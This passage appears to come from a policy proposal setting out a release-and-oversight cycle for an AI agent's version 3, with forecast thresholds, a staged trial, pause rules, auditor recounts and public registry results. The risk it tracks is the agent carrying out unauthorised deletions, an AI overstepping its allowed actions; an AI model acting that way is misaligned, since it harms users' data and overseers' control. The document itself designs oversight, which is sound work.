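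4. **24 January: the developer decides on release.** It must delay if the top of its forecast range is above 8 per 100,000, if the auditor cannot reproduce its results or if the safety case doesn't meet the regulator's limit on catastrophic risk. Its range is 2 to 6, so the deletion forecast does not prevent release.
5. **25 to 31 January: the developer runs a trial.** One user in 25 gets version 3, which gives about 100,000 sessions. The developer pauses if reviewers confirm more than 8 unauthorised deletions. If sessions are independent and the true rate is 4 per 100,000, this would cause a needless pause about 2 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 20, a pause is almost certain.
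6. **February: the developer releases the agent to everyone and monitors it.** If any event on the panel's list occurs, the developer withdraws version 3 within a day and tells the regulator. It also pauses if confirmed deletions rise clearly above 8 per 100,000. The agent returns only after the auditor has checked the repair, and the developer registers a new forecast for the repaired version.
7. **Early March: the developer counts, and the auditor recounts.** The developer applies the registered grader to a random sample of one million sessions. The auditor draws a separate sample from the full logs on the developer's own computers, so that private conversations do not leave the company, and reads some unflagged sessions as well as flagged ones.
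8. **31 March: the registry publishes the result.** It gives the forecast, both counts, the score and the baseline's score, whether or not the developer likes them. If the developer has not supplied the outcome, the registry publishes the fixed poor score agreed in advance.
9. **April: the panel revises the thresholds.** It uses the developer's whole record, including the forecasts for versions it never released, to decide how much to allow for error in the next cycle.

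In the European Union, the Commission could use its powers over general-purpose models against a developer who ignored a pause, if the developer had also broken the AI Act. Elsewhere, a developer might have to bind itself by contract, for example with its insurers or largest customers.
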